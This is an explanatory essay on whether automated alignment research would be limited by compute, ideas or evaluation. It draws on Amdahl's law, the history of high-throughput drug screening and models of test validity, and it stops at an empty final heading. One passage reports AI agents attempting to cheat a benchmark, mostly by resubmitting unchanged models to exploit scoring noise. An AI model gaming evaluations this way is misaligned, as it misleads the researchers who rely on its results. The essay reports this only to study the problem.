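# Would automated alignment research be limited by experiments or by ideas?

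## What would it mean for experiments, not ideas, to limit alignment research?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Most of it now concerns large language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants, and much of it is experimental. For example, a researcher finds that a model lies, flatters its users or helps with something harmful, changes its training, and tests whether the behaviour has stopped. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave much of this work to AI agents, which are language models that search the literature, write and run code, and keep working for hours or days without further instructions. An automated alignment researcher is an agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human help.

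As such agents improve, good ideas may become easy to produce, but alignment research might still not become fast. An experiment takes computing power and time no matter how clever its designer is, and its result is of little use if nobody can tell whether it is right.

### One experiment from start to finish

Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, answers correctly when asked for the capital of Australia. But it tends to give a false answer if the user offers a $200 tip for saying what they want to hear, or if it has to continue a text that gives the capital as Sydney. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, class this as deception because the model contradicts the answer it gives without such pressure. They collected remedies from experienced human researchers and from AI agents.

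The best human proposal was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to the plain question. The researcher planned to ask the model about 1,000 short science questions several times each, in neutral wording, and keep the ones it reliably got right. A program would then add pressure to each of those questions, such as a bribe or a false premise. The training data, about 1,000 examples, would pair the pressured prompts with the model's own honest answers. It would include cases where the pressure favoured the true answer, so that the model didn't simply learn to contradict people. The whole procedure would take roughly half an hour on one GPU.

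Next comes measurement. Chen and colleagues used three benchmarks for this failure, a benchmark being a fixed set of test items with an automatic score. For each one they computed the share of the gap to a perfect score that the training had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was a geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark got zero. The best agent-designed method, which used the same core idea as the human-designed one, closed 82% of the gap.

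Someone then has to interpret the 82% result. The trained model might be more honest, or it might have picked up a habit that suits these benchmarks. To help tell which, Chen and colleagues tried the method on a deception benchmark that the agents had never seen, and in open-ended conversations where another AI invented new scenarios. The trained model also scored 9.5 to 12 points lower on an instruction-following test, but the study's check for lost ability could detect only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. So the honesty training may have made the model a worse assistant, or the drop may be noise.

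The research loop consists of proposing, building, running, measuring and judging, and the result of each round shapes the next proposal. The participants in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* divided their work similarly, into creating hypotheses and designing, running and analysing experiments, plus communication and reading.

An automated alignment researcher follows the same loop. In Chen and colleagues' set-up, five agents work on one failure in parallel. Each reads a shared survey of earlier methods and a leaderboard of scores, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and writes a short paper on its choice before it has any results. It then writes the training code, which a separate AI monitor checks against the paper and the rules of the study. The agent trains the model, sends it to an evaluator that returns only aggregate scores, posts the outcome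 to a forum, and starts again with a memory file of what it has already tried. The agents do nearly all the proposing, building and running, but people defined success in advance by choosing the benchmarks. They also inspected about 25 test items and 25 model answers from each benchmark by hand beforehand.

The steps don't have to follow a fixed order. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents did worse with a prescribed workflow than without one. When no workflow was prescribed, the agents tested an idea's premise quickly and with little compute before committing to a full training run.

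### Three things that could run short

A bottleneck is the input for which one more unit would raise research output most, while more of the others would add little. If a group has fifty untested ideas and a single GPU, a fifty-first idea adds almost nothing, but a second GPU nearly doubles what the group finds out. If the same group has fifty GPUs, it will soon run out of ideas to test, and ideas become the bottleneck. Which input is the bottleneck therefore depends on how much of everything else a laboratory already has, and it can change within months if one input becomes easy to get. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* presents a model in which adding thinking while computing power stays fixed raises research speed only towards a ceiling.

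The bottleneck in alignment research could be cognition, experiment throughput or evaluation. Cognition is the thinking that goes into generating ideas, designing experiments and interpreting results, whether people or AI systems do it. Experiment throughput is the number of experiments completed per unit of time. It differs from cycle time, which is the wait from proposing an experiment to having its result. Ten times as many GPUs can raise throughput tenfold without changing the cycle time. Evaluation is finding out whether a result or a method is good, by measurement or by judgement.

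People often run throughput and evaluation together, as if "more experiments" and "more knowledge" were the same thing. They can come apart completely. Suppose a test has random error with variance σ², and also a systematic error b, because it measures something slightly different from what the researcher cares about. The average of n runs then has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n

More runs shrink σ²/n towards nothing and leave b² untouched. A laboratory can run a million such tests and end up very precisely wrong.

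Chen and colleagues' agents sometimes ran more experiments without anyone learning anything. The study flagged 39 attempts at cheating, and in 26 of them an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope that noise would produce a higher score.

The same study also describes a real shortage of each kind. Some serious failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and observing them reliably may take many long runs, so more computing power would help. Other failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. Without a benchmark, agents can't measure their progress, even with more GPUs.

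### Amdahl's law

How much can faster thinking speed up a project that also has to wait for experiments? The usual starting point is a formula from computer design. Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 for single fast processors over machines with many processors, on the ground that some part of every program has to run in sequence. Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give the modern version:

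speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that is accelerated, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If the original time is 1, the unaccelerated part still takes 1 − f and the accelerated part now takes f/s. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new, or 1/((1 − f) + f/s). As s grows without limit, f/s approaches 0 and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f).

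Suppose thinking takes 60% of a research project's time, and building, running and waiting for experiments take the other 40%. Thinking ten times as fast makes the whole project 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2, times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would only raise that to 1/0.4, or 2.5, so the first tenfold gain provides most of the benefit. After that gain, experiments take up 87% of the remaining time and are the bottleneck. Another tenfold gain in thinking speed would bring the total speed-up to about 2.5, while halving experiment time instead would bring it to about 3.8. The limit depends on the share of time that thinking takes at the start. *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2017) uses the example of a 75% share, which gives a maximum speed-up of four.

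The formula assumes a fixed job, so 2.5 should not be read as a forecast. That assumption has failed before. Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors, for programs in which the sequential part took 0.4 to 0.8% of the time. Amdahl's law would give speed-ups of about 110 to 200. The reported speed-ups were higher because people use a bigger machine to run a bigger problem, rather than to finish the same problem sooner, and mostly the parallel part grows.

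Research has some of the same slack. Ten machines can run ten experiments in the time of one if no experiment has to wait for another's result, so the 40% can shrink too. But doubling the number of experiments won't necessarily double progress. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two research teams could do the same work, and the second copy of a discovery is nearly worthless.

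The more important omission, for the question here, is that thinking and experimenting are not separate. A good researcher needs fewer experiments. If better thinking cuts the number of experiments by a factor k, the formula becomes

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f)/k + f/s)

and in the example above, infinitely fast thinking that also halves the experiments needed gives a speed-up of five. With k at four it gives ten. A passage that *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* reproduces grants that excellent choices of experiment can make up for some slowness elsewhere, while insisting that the slowest step can still hold up the whole process. Much of the disagreement about automated research comes down to how large k can get.

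Neither version accounts for evaluation. Both measure the time until a project ends, so a project that reaches a false conclusion scores as well as one that reaches a true conclusion just as quickly.

### Who thinks what

Wen and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that human researchers are the bottleneck today, since the field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. In the same article, after their agents had beaten a human baseline on one well-defined problem, they wrote that the bottleneck is now moving to designing evaluations, which requires finding measures that agents can improve without merely exploiting them.

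Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language account of that work, adds that the volume of ideas might make up for a lack of "research taste", the knack of sensing which ideas will work. This is plausible, but testing many ideas takes more runs and more evaluation in exchange for less thought, so it works only where each run takes little compute and the score is reliable. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, doubt that scores would be reliable in much of alignment research. They argue that hard-to-supervise tasks could lead to convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

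The argument that experiments are the limit comes mainly from research on making AI more capable. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) draws on interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies, who were asked to imagine 900 times as much cognitive labour. It concludes that computing power for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues instead that institutions are the limit.

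Others think cognition still matters most. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, expects AI to quickly take over the execution of well-specified experiments. He thinks the judgement needed to turn a vague worry about AI into a precise question, and to decide which questions matter, will stay scarce. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) offers some evidence for this view. When agents got faster GPUs, an automated reviewer's score for their papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the study attributes the lack of improvement to the agents' experiment design. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the study covered only eight research topics with three trials each and used a reviewer that it found too generous to agents.

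Designing a good evaluation takes ideas, so both Africa, and Wen and colleagues, are partly describing the same scarce skill in different terms. But someone still has to check empirically whether an evaluation predicts how a model will behave once millions of people use it.

### Why look at drugs and materials

Agents haven't been doing alignment experiments long enough to show what happens in the long run, but two other fields automated their experiments earlier. Drug companies adopted high-throughput screening, in which robots test very large numbers of compounds against a biological target. Materials chemists have built self-driving laboratories, where software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. In both fields, the quick test doesn't directly measure the goal. A compound that acts on a protein in a dish may do nothing for a patient, much as a model with a good benchmark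 score may behave badly in use. Both fields can therefore show what happens when throughput rises greatly but evaluation doesn't improve with it.

The comparison is fair for much of alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people can assess it. For some work, they can check whether a number went up. In "normal science", such as biology, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data. In conceptual research, they can do little except think about it. He puts a large part of alignment research in normal science. But the comparison is less fair in two respects. Anyone can copy a trained model at almost no cost, unlike a flask or a patient, so experiments may be easier to multiply in AI than the older fields suggest. And the conceptual part of alignment research has no close counterpart in a screening laboratory.

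## What happened when drug companies could test far more compounds?

A drug project usually starts with a target, which is a molecule in the body, most often a protein, that researchers believe contributes to a disease. They build an assay, a small test that gives a signal when a compound acts on the target, and test compounds with it. Compounds that give a signal are called hits, and chemists make variants of them to find one that also dissolves, reaches the right tissue and doesn't poison the liver. Researchers test the best variants in animals, and then a few of those in people.

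Trials in people have three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, a web page that follows drugs designed with AI, gives these figures from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug in the United States:

| Phase | Participants | Main question | Share of drugs that move on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 to 100 people | Is it safe, and at what dose? | about 70% |
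| 2 | up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? | about 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work better than the alternative? | about 25% to 30% |

On these figures, if 100 compounds enter trials, 30 fail in Phase 1, 47 in Phase 2 and 16 or 17 in Phase 3, which leaves six or seven. A company usually first learns whether a compound helps patients in Phase 2, often after years of work on the project.

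Until the 1980s chemists mostly made compounds one at a time, and biologists tested them in small batches, often in live animals. In the 1990s companies automated both jobs. Combinatorial chemistry joins a set of building blocks in every possible combination, so ten choices at each of three positions yield 1,000 molecules. In high-throughput screening, robots pipette compounds into plastic plates with hundreds of tiny wells and run one test per well.

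Screeners watched the quality of these tests closely. Their usual measure is Z′, which Macarron, Banks and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of high-throughput screening in biomedical research*, describe as an indication of how well the signal separates from the background:

Z′ = 1 − 3(σ₊ + σ₋) / |μ₊ − μ₋|

Here μ₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation of wells that should give a signal, and μ₋ and σ₋ are the same for wells that should not. With means of 100 and 10 and standard deviations of 5, Z′ is about 0.67, which is good. But Z′ reflects only the random error in a test, not the systematic error, so a company can reach 0.67 with a target that has nothing to do with the disease.

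### Eroom's law

In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012) compared improvements in drug-discovery tools with the industry's output. Combinatorial chemistry had let each chemist make perhaps 800 times more drug-like molecules a year, and the cost of screening a compound library against a protein had fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved roughly every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall. They called this pattern Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law, which describes the long exponential improvement in computer chips.

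These numbers are rough. Halving every nine years from 1950 to 2010 would give a hundredfold fall, the figure in the OECD's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, while an 80-fold fall means halving every nine and a half years. The measure is also crude. As the OECD essay points out, an FDA approval today is not the same thing as one from the 1960s, and a Covid vaccine that protects billions of people counts no more than a drug with a marginal benefit. Still, it's hard to attribute a fall this large to the way it was measured.

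The success rate in trials is a better way to judge screening than drugs per dollar. If mass screening had found better compounds, a larger share of them should have succeeded in trials. But according to Scannell and colleagues, the share of small molecules (ordinary chemical drugs, not large proteins such as antibodies) that succeeded in trials stayed roughly flat for 50 years.

### Four explanations

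Scannell and colleagues proposed four causes of the decline. Two of them have little to do with experiments.

One problem for drug companies is known as "better than the Beatles". They are in roughly the position of a music business where each new song has to beat the Beatles, whose records cost nothing and never grow stale. When a drug's patent expires, other firms sell generic copies, often at about a tenth of the old price. Generics made up around a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%, according to the OECD essay. A new blood-pressure drug may be a good idea and still have no market, so companies move to diseases that nobody knows how to treat.

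The "throw money at it" tendency is the management habit of adding staff and projects. Companies did this because research had been profitable for decades, especially for those that were first to market. It raises spending whether or not it raises output.

The "cautious regulator" problem concerns only the experiments at the end of the process, the trials in people. Regulators tolerate less risk after each drug disaster and seldom relax the rules later, so these trials become larger, slower and more expensive.

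The "basic research–brute force" bias matters most for automated research. It is the tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology and mass screening improve the odds that a compound will be safe and effective in people. A company with this bias focuses on the early steps, where it can count more and more compounds. An AI laboratory that judged its progress by the number of training runs could make the same mistake.

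Scannell and colleagues didn't measure how much each cause contributed. They hoped to provoke a more systematic analysis. So one can accept the decline that Eroom's law describes and still doubt that brute force caused much of it.

### A million compounds or a thousand

As part of their case against brute force, they contrast screening a fixed library of about a million compounds with the older practice of slow, guided iteration over about a thousand. A screen can find only what is already in the library, and a million compounds is a tiny sample of what is possible. Macarron and colleagues put the number of possible drug-like molecules at up to 10³⁰, in which case a library of a million would hold one in 10²⁴ of them.

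Suppose instead that a team makes 1,000 compounds in 50 rounds of 20. After each round it keeps the best one, works out why it did better, and designs the next 20 around it. By the end it may be working on molecules that nobody would have thought to put in a library. Each test is also more useful, because its result changes what the team makes next. In a screen, the robot tests the next compound whatever the last result was. But at two weeks a round, 50 rounds take almost two years, and buying more robots won't shorten them much.

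In practice the contrast is less stark, since chemists also iterate on screening hits. The bigger change may be in the evidence that guided them. Raminderpal Singh and Jack Scannell write in Drug Target Review that researchers between the 1950s and the 1970s could move quickly from the laboratory to human trials. Every major class of antidepressants came from giving compounds to people and observing the effects. In Scannell's words, "people are a pretty good model of people." Later teams could no longer do this, for good ethical reasons, and relied on tests in proteins, cell cultures and animals. Singh and Scannell argue that when such a test predicts human outcomes poorly, running it faster only produces false positives faster. Scannell has also built a mathematical model in which a test's accuracy can matter more than its speed.

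Chen and colleagues' AI agents worked more like the guided team than the screening robot, because they built on each other's results. But benchmark scores guided every round, so the worry about what steers the search fully applies to them.

### Was screening to blame?

The decline described by Eroom's law starts in 1950, about four decades before robotic screening. If the 80-fold fall was steady, output per dollar had already dropped about 19-fold by 1990 and fell about another fourfold by 2010. Screening can't have caused most of that decline, and it may have caused none of it. The decline might even have been steeper without screening, but there is no way to test that.

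Another reason cheap screening did so little to reduce the total cost of a drug is that savings on one step are limited to that step's share of the cost, as in Amdahl's law. If finding hits takes 5% of a company's research budget, making that step free cuts the cost of a drug by 5%. To save more, screening had to deliver compounds that failed less often later on. The flat success rate is evidence that it didn't, unless the problems were getting harder at the same time.

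Drug companies were probably taking on riskier projects. *The productivity crisis in pharmaceutical R&D* (Pammolli, Magazzini and Riccaboni, 2011) studied projects on more than 28,000 compounds and found that the decline in R&D productivity went along with a move into areas where the risk of failure is high. According to *Is There a Productivity Crisis in Pharmaceutical R&D?* (Riccaboni, 2012), cancer and immune-system drugs, with an average success rate of 1.8%, grew from 21.8% of projects in the 1990s to 29.8% in 2000–2007. Heart and circulation drugs, with a success rate of 4.9%, shrank from 10.7% to 6.2%. Projects begun in 2000–2004 were expected to yield less than half as many new drugs per year as those begun in the 1990s. Riccaboni argues that the probability of success would have stayed constant if companies had kept the same mix of projects.

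I̶t̶ is worth checking how far the shift goes.

If each of the eleven broad disease areas in Riccaboni's table kept its average success rate and only the mix of areas changed, the overall rate would fall from about 4.5% to 4.2%, far less than a halving. His calculation uses a much finer classification, so most of the effect would have to come from moves towards harder diseases within each area. He also reports that failure rates rose at every stage, a worse record than the flat one in Scannell and colleagues. Harder problems explain part of the decline, but how much depends heavily on how finely one sorts the diseases.

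Macarron and colleagues call it a myth that screening lowered productivity or stifled creativity. They present it as one proven tool among several, essential for finding new chemotypes (families of molecules unlike those already known). Maraviroc, an HIV drug, and sitagliptin, a diabetes drug, were both developed from screening hits.

Timing also supports the defence of screening. Supporters told McGee, a trade journalist, that investments in screening were only just maturing. By Riccaboni's figures, the average time from patent to launch rose from 9.7 years in the 1990s to 13.9 years from 2000. A compound patented in 1997 might therefore reach patients in 2011, just too late to count in Scannell and colleagues' data. But even David Burns, a supporter who managed screening at Abbott Laboratories and later co-wrote a paper with Macarron, told McGee that screening was "not the panacea".

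Another way to judge the modern method is to trace successful drugs back to their origins. *How were new medicines discovered?* did this for drugs approved between 1999 and 2008 that worked in a new way. Among the small molecules, 28 came from phenotypic screening, in which researchers look for a useful effect on whole cells or animals without choosing a target first. Only 17 came from target-based work, although the industry had concentrated on that approach. *The discovery of first-in-class drugs* (2014) extended the period to 2013 and found that 78 of 113 such drugs came from target-based work. The two papers' totals aren't directly comparable, because the later one includes biologics, such as antibodies, as well as small molecules. The totals also don't isolate the effect of testing more compounds, since robots can run phenotypic screens too. But they weaken the claim that the industry's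 newer methods simply failed.

Testing far more compounds was not enough to raise the output of new drugs, because other things were limiting it. The record is not good evidence that the extra testing did harm, or that it would be wasted where the tests are good.

### The recovery after 2010

The decline stopped at about the time Scannell and colleagues described it. The FDA approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year until around 2010, and according to the OECD essay, the number has roughly doubled since. The rise has been uneven, with only 37 approvals in 2022. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 40 approvals by 11 September, a pace of about 57 a year. Brooks (2026), in *FDA News Recap*, counted 22 new therapies in the third quarter, the busiest of the year so far.

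Spending rose as well. *Analysis of pharma R&D productivity* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2023) found that 16 large companies spent $1.54 trillion on research between 2001 and 2020 and launched 251 new drugs, or about $6.2 billion per drug. Split by decade, its figures give roughly $7 billion per drug in 2001–2010 and $5.7 billion in 2011–2020. This improvement is small compared with the 80-fold fall in productivity.

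In *The endless frontier?*, Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues (2020) studied more than 50,000 projects and found that failure rates were lower than in the 2000s but still higher than in the 1990s. The fall since the 2000s was statistically significant in every phase except Phase 3. Companies also stopped unsuccessful projects sooner. The newer successful drugs tended to serve relatively small groups of patients, so counting approvals overstates the gain in health.

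The OECD essay attributes the recovery in output to genetics. When a single faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can identify the patients who share the fault and build laboratory tests that predict fairly well what will help them. These diseases are often rare, which fits the smaller patient groups. If this is right, output recovered where the tests got better, and that would be the best evidence in this history that evaluation had been the bottleneck. But Pammolli and colleagues note that the FDA was also working to speed up approvals, and granted 44% of requests for its "breakthrough" fast track in 2016–2018, up from 33% in 2013–2015. Drugs from the screening boom were also arriving by then, and nobody has cleanly separated these explanations.

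### Drugs designed with AI

Screening robots increased the number of compounds a company could test. AI mainly improves the choice of which compounds to make and test, so it is closer to adding cognition. The early gains are large. Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI, cut the time to choose a candidate for development from 2.5–4 years to 12–18 months, according to *AI制药下半场* (2026), a report on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. More than 173 AI-discovered drug programmes are in human trials, 15 of them in Phase 3, according to the same report.

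As of October 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval. AIAIAI.FYI lists zasocitinib as the closest, with a decision due in early 2027. Its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and people dispute whether it counts as AI-discovered. In August 2026, Merck and Moderna announced positive Phase 3 results for intismeran, an AI-assisted cancer vaccine tailored to each patient and given alongside an existing drug.

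AI-discovered drugs do well in Phase 1, where 虎嗅网 puts their success rate at 80% to 90%. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, warns that this advantage might not last into later trials, citing Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, which never got past an early trial. Phase 1 mostly tests safety, and a well-designed molecule can be safe and still act on the wrong target. If later success rates stayed the same, raising Phase 1 success from 70% to 85% would get about 20% more drugs through trials. Raising only Phase 2 success, from 33% to 50%, would get about 50% more through.

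*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a perspective by Andreas Bender, Scannell, David Shaywitz and others, also argues that improvements around Phase 2 would matter most. Shaywitz explains in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that much AI work still goes into finding molecules that bind to a target, because data on binding are plentiful. Databases list over a million such biologically active molecules, compared with only thousands of marketed drugs. He reports a similar argument from Daphne Koller, the founder of the drug company insitro, that AI aimed at poorly understood biology may mostly produce failures faster.

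The bottleneck varies by step, though. In another essay for the OECD, Szalay estimates that cutting the failure rate by a fifth at every step, for example from 30% to 24%, would halve the cost of a project. But Szalay finds that in the earliest steps, running fewer experiments saves more than failing less often. Better thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed, which is the same effect as the factor k in the extended version of Amdahl's law.

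Rentosertib, Insilico's drug for a lung-scarring disease, is the strongest test so far of whether better thinking can improve drug discovery. Insilico used AI to choose both the drug's target and its molecule, and the drug entered Phase 3 in July 2026. If it works, that will be some evidence that better thinking can help choose targets, where faster screening seems to have helped least. One drug would not be conclusive, though, and patients will take as long to respond to it as to any other drug.

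## Why can a slightly worse test cancel a large gain in speed?

Drug companies tested far more compounds than before, yet the share that succeeded in patients didn't rise. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) built a statistical model in which this can happen even if every robot testing the compounds works perfectly. They treat research as using an imperfect test to find rare good candidates. Their model was written for drugs, but the same mathematics applies if the candidates are training methods and the test is a benchmark.

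### The model

Each candidate has two numbers. Y is its score on the test, and R is its true value, which for a drug means how well it would work in patients. Across all candidates, both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The test's predictive validity is the correlation between them:

ρ = cov(Y, R) / (σ_Y σ_R)

Here cov is the covariance and the σs are the standard deviations. At ρ = 1 the test ranks candidates exactly by their true value, and at ρ = 0 it does no better than picking at random.

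A candidate passes the test if Y reaches a threshold y, and it is a good candidate if R reaches a threshold r. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of passing candidates that are good:

PPV = P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y)

Throughput enters the model through y. A laboratory that wants one candidate and can test 100 can insist on a score in the top 1%, about 2.3 standard deviations above average. If it can test 1,000, it can insist on the top 0.1%, or 3.09 standard deviations. Faster testing helps here only by letting the laboratory be choosier, which is useful only to the extent that high scores correlate with high true values.

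Scannell, Bosley and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, give an example in which one candidate in 1,000 is good and the laboratory picks the top-scoring one in 10,000. With ρ = 0.4, the PPV is 5%. Raising ρ to 0.5 doubles it to 10%. To get the same improvement from speed alone, the laboratory would have to test about 40 times as many candidates. A laboratory that becomes 40 times faster, but whose test's ρ falls from 0.5 to 0.4, therefore ends up with about the same PPV as before.

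Scannell and Bosley found that over much of the range they examined, changing ρ by 0.1 had a larger effect than changing throughput tenfold, and sometimes larger than changing it a hundredfold. Throughput still had a large effect when ρ was high and good candidates were very rare. When ρ was very low, even increasing throughput by several orders of magnitude barely helped.

### A worked example: the best of N

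A simpler calculation, which is an illustration and not one of Scannell and Bosley's results, makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose a laboratory tests N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Under the model's assumptions,

R = ρY + √(1 − ρ²) Z

where Z stands for everything about a candidate that the test misses. Z is also standard normal, and it is independent of Y. Picking a high Y therefore does nothing for Z, which averages 0 among the winners. The winner's expected true value is ρ·m(N), where m(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws:

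m(N) = N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx

Here φ is the normal density and Φ is the probability of a draw below x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives this integral in a more general form, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* has values for many N. The last three columns of the table below show the winner's expected true value in standard deviations.

| Candidates tested | m(N) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.65 |
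| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.94 | 2.11 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 2.31 | 2.50 |

At ρ = 0.5, testing 1,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the winner's expected value from 1.25 to 1.62. Raising ρ to 0.65 achieves the same with only 100 candidates. The next tenfold increase in testing adds only about 0.3, because m(N) stays below √(2 ln N), which grows very slowly. With ten billion candidates, m(N) is 6.45, so the winner's expected value at ρ = 0.5 is 3.22, which a perfect test (ρ = 1) would match with 1,000 candidates.

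But a tenfold increase in testing sometimes beats an extra 0.1 of validity. Starting from 100 candidates and ρ = 0.5, testing ten times as many gives 1.62, while raising ρ to 0.6 gives 1.50. Starting from 1,000, the two are about equal. A team limited to 20 training runs would gain more from having 200 (1.37) than from a test with ρ = 0.6 (1.12). In this model, a slightly worse test would therefore cancel a large gain in speed mainly at laboratories that already test a lot.

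### Adding more tests

A laboratory with a mediocre test might try to compensate by adding more tests. Scannell and Bosley modelled this for a pool in which one candidate in ten is good and each test passes the top tenth of the original pool. In their model, the tests correlate with each other as strongly as they do with true value.

| Tests used | Correlation | Candidates tested per true success |
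| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 0.9 | 14 |
| Two | 0.7 | 33 |
| Three | 0.6 | 70 |

A perfect test would need ten. The single good test also has a higher PPV than either combination. Each additional test removes some bad candidates but also rejects some good ones, so the laboratory has to test more candidates to find another good one.

Scannell and Bosley found that a second test can even make the selection worse when it correlates strongly with the first test but weakly with true value. Suppose the first test has a correlation of 0.5 with true value, the second has a correlation of 0.2, and the two tests correlate at 0.8 with each other. If a laboratory takes the top tenth of candidates on the first test, their average true value is 0.88. If it also requires a score in the top tenth on the second test, the average falls to 0.73. Among candidates with equal scores on the first test, those with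 higher scores on the second are worse on average, because much of what the two tests share is error.

So agreement between two tests isn't reassuring in itself. Three AI benchmarks with the same flaw might be closer in value to one benchmark than to three. Scannell and colleagues apply this to cancer research, where critics object that different sets of laboratory-grown cancer cells give conflicting results. If so, pooling the results would be more informative than if the sets agreed. But few candidates do well on every one of several dissimilar tests, so a laboratory that combines such tests has to test more candidates.

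### When the highest scores are errors

The model assumes normal distributions. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions and often, but not always, got similar results. The most worrying non-normal case is a test that occasionally makes a huge error.

In the best-of-N example with ρ = 0.5, suppose one candidate in 1,000 triggers a fault in the test and scores 6 whatever its true value. The expected true value of the top scorer is now 1.13 among 100 candidates, 0.60 among 1,000, and almost exactly 0 among 10,000, where the top scorer has nearly always triggered the fault. Testing more candidates now makes the selected one worse on average, but you couldn't tell this from the correlation across all candidates, which barely changes, from 0.50 to 0.49.

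This is a case of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models each score as the true value plus an independent error. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If very large errors are common enough (a power law with a heavier tail than the true values have), the correlation becomes negative, so choosing a higher score means choosing a worse candidate. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and finds the same kind of effect when large errors are rare. It also gives an example with heavy-tailed errors in which over-optimisation occurs.

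El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest that when a test's errors are heavy-tailed, selecting a fraction smaller than roughly √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. By this rule, a test with ρ = 0.9 shouldn't be used to select less than the top 49%, and safely selecting the top 1% would require ρ = 0.99995. If all tests had heavy-tailed errors, nearly all mass screening would be pointless.

Experience with docking suggests that the problem isn't that bad. Docking programs calculate how well a molecule fits into a protein, and they can now search billions of molecules. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compared searches of 2.6 billion and 7 million molecules. When the researchers tested top scorers in the laboratory, those from the larger library were more potent, although they tested only 34 from the smaller one. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with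 ChemSTEP* cites other comparisons that point the same way. But *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods* warns that larger libraries also make it more likely that molecules will score well because of weaknesses in the program. The laboratory results show that more docking can find molecules that bind better, but not whether those molecules help patients, for which ρ is much lower.

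### Better ideas and repeated rounds

The calculations so far draw every candidate from the same pool. Better ideas would improve the pool itself. Scannell and Bosley give a formula for this, although they leave the question of how to choose the pool to others:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

The odds are the ratio of good candidates to bad ones, and the two rates are the shares of good and of bad candidates that pass. Doubling the odds at the start doubles them at the end, however good the test is. In the best-of-100 example, ideas that were on average 0.37 standard deviations better would help as much as ten times the throughput. This is a strong point in favour of cognition. But picking promising ideas in advance is itself a test. Scannell and colleagues count the "gut feel" of experienced scientists as a test with its own predictive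 validity.

The model also leaves out learning between rounds. Suppose a team can run 100 tests at ρ = 0.5. If it runs them all at once and keeps the winner, the expected true value is 1.25. It could instead run ten rounds of ten, testing variants of the previous winner each time. If the variants differ from their parent with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the test ranks them as well as it ranked the original candidates, each round adds about 0.38. Ten rounds add 3.8, about three times the gain from the same number of tests. Feedback can therefore matter more than the number of tests, though ten rounds take ten times as long as one if every round takes the same time.

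Learning can also reduce the number of tests needed. *Accelerating high-throughput virtual screening through molecular pool-based active learning* used a program that learned from each batch of docking scores which molecules to try next. In a library of more than 99 million molecules, it found 89.3% of the 50,000 top scorers after docking only a small fraction. Better choices meant fewer experiments, which is the factor k in the extended Amdahl's law. But the top scorers were ranked by the docking score itself, so the program learned to predict Y with less work and did not change ρ.

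### Candidates designed to pass the test

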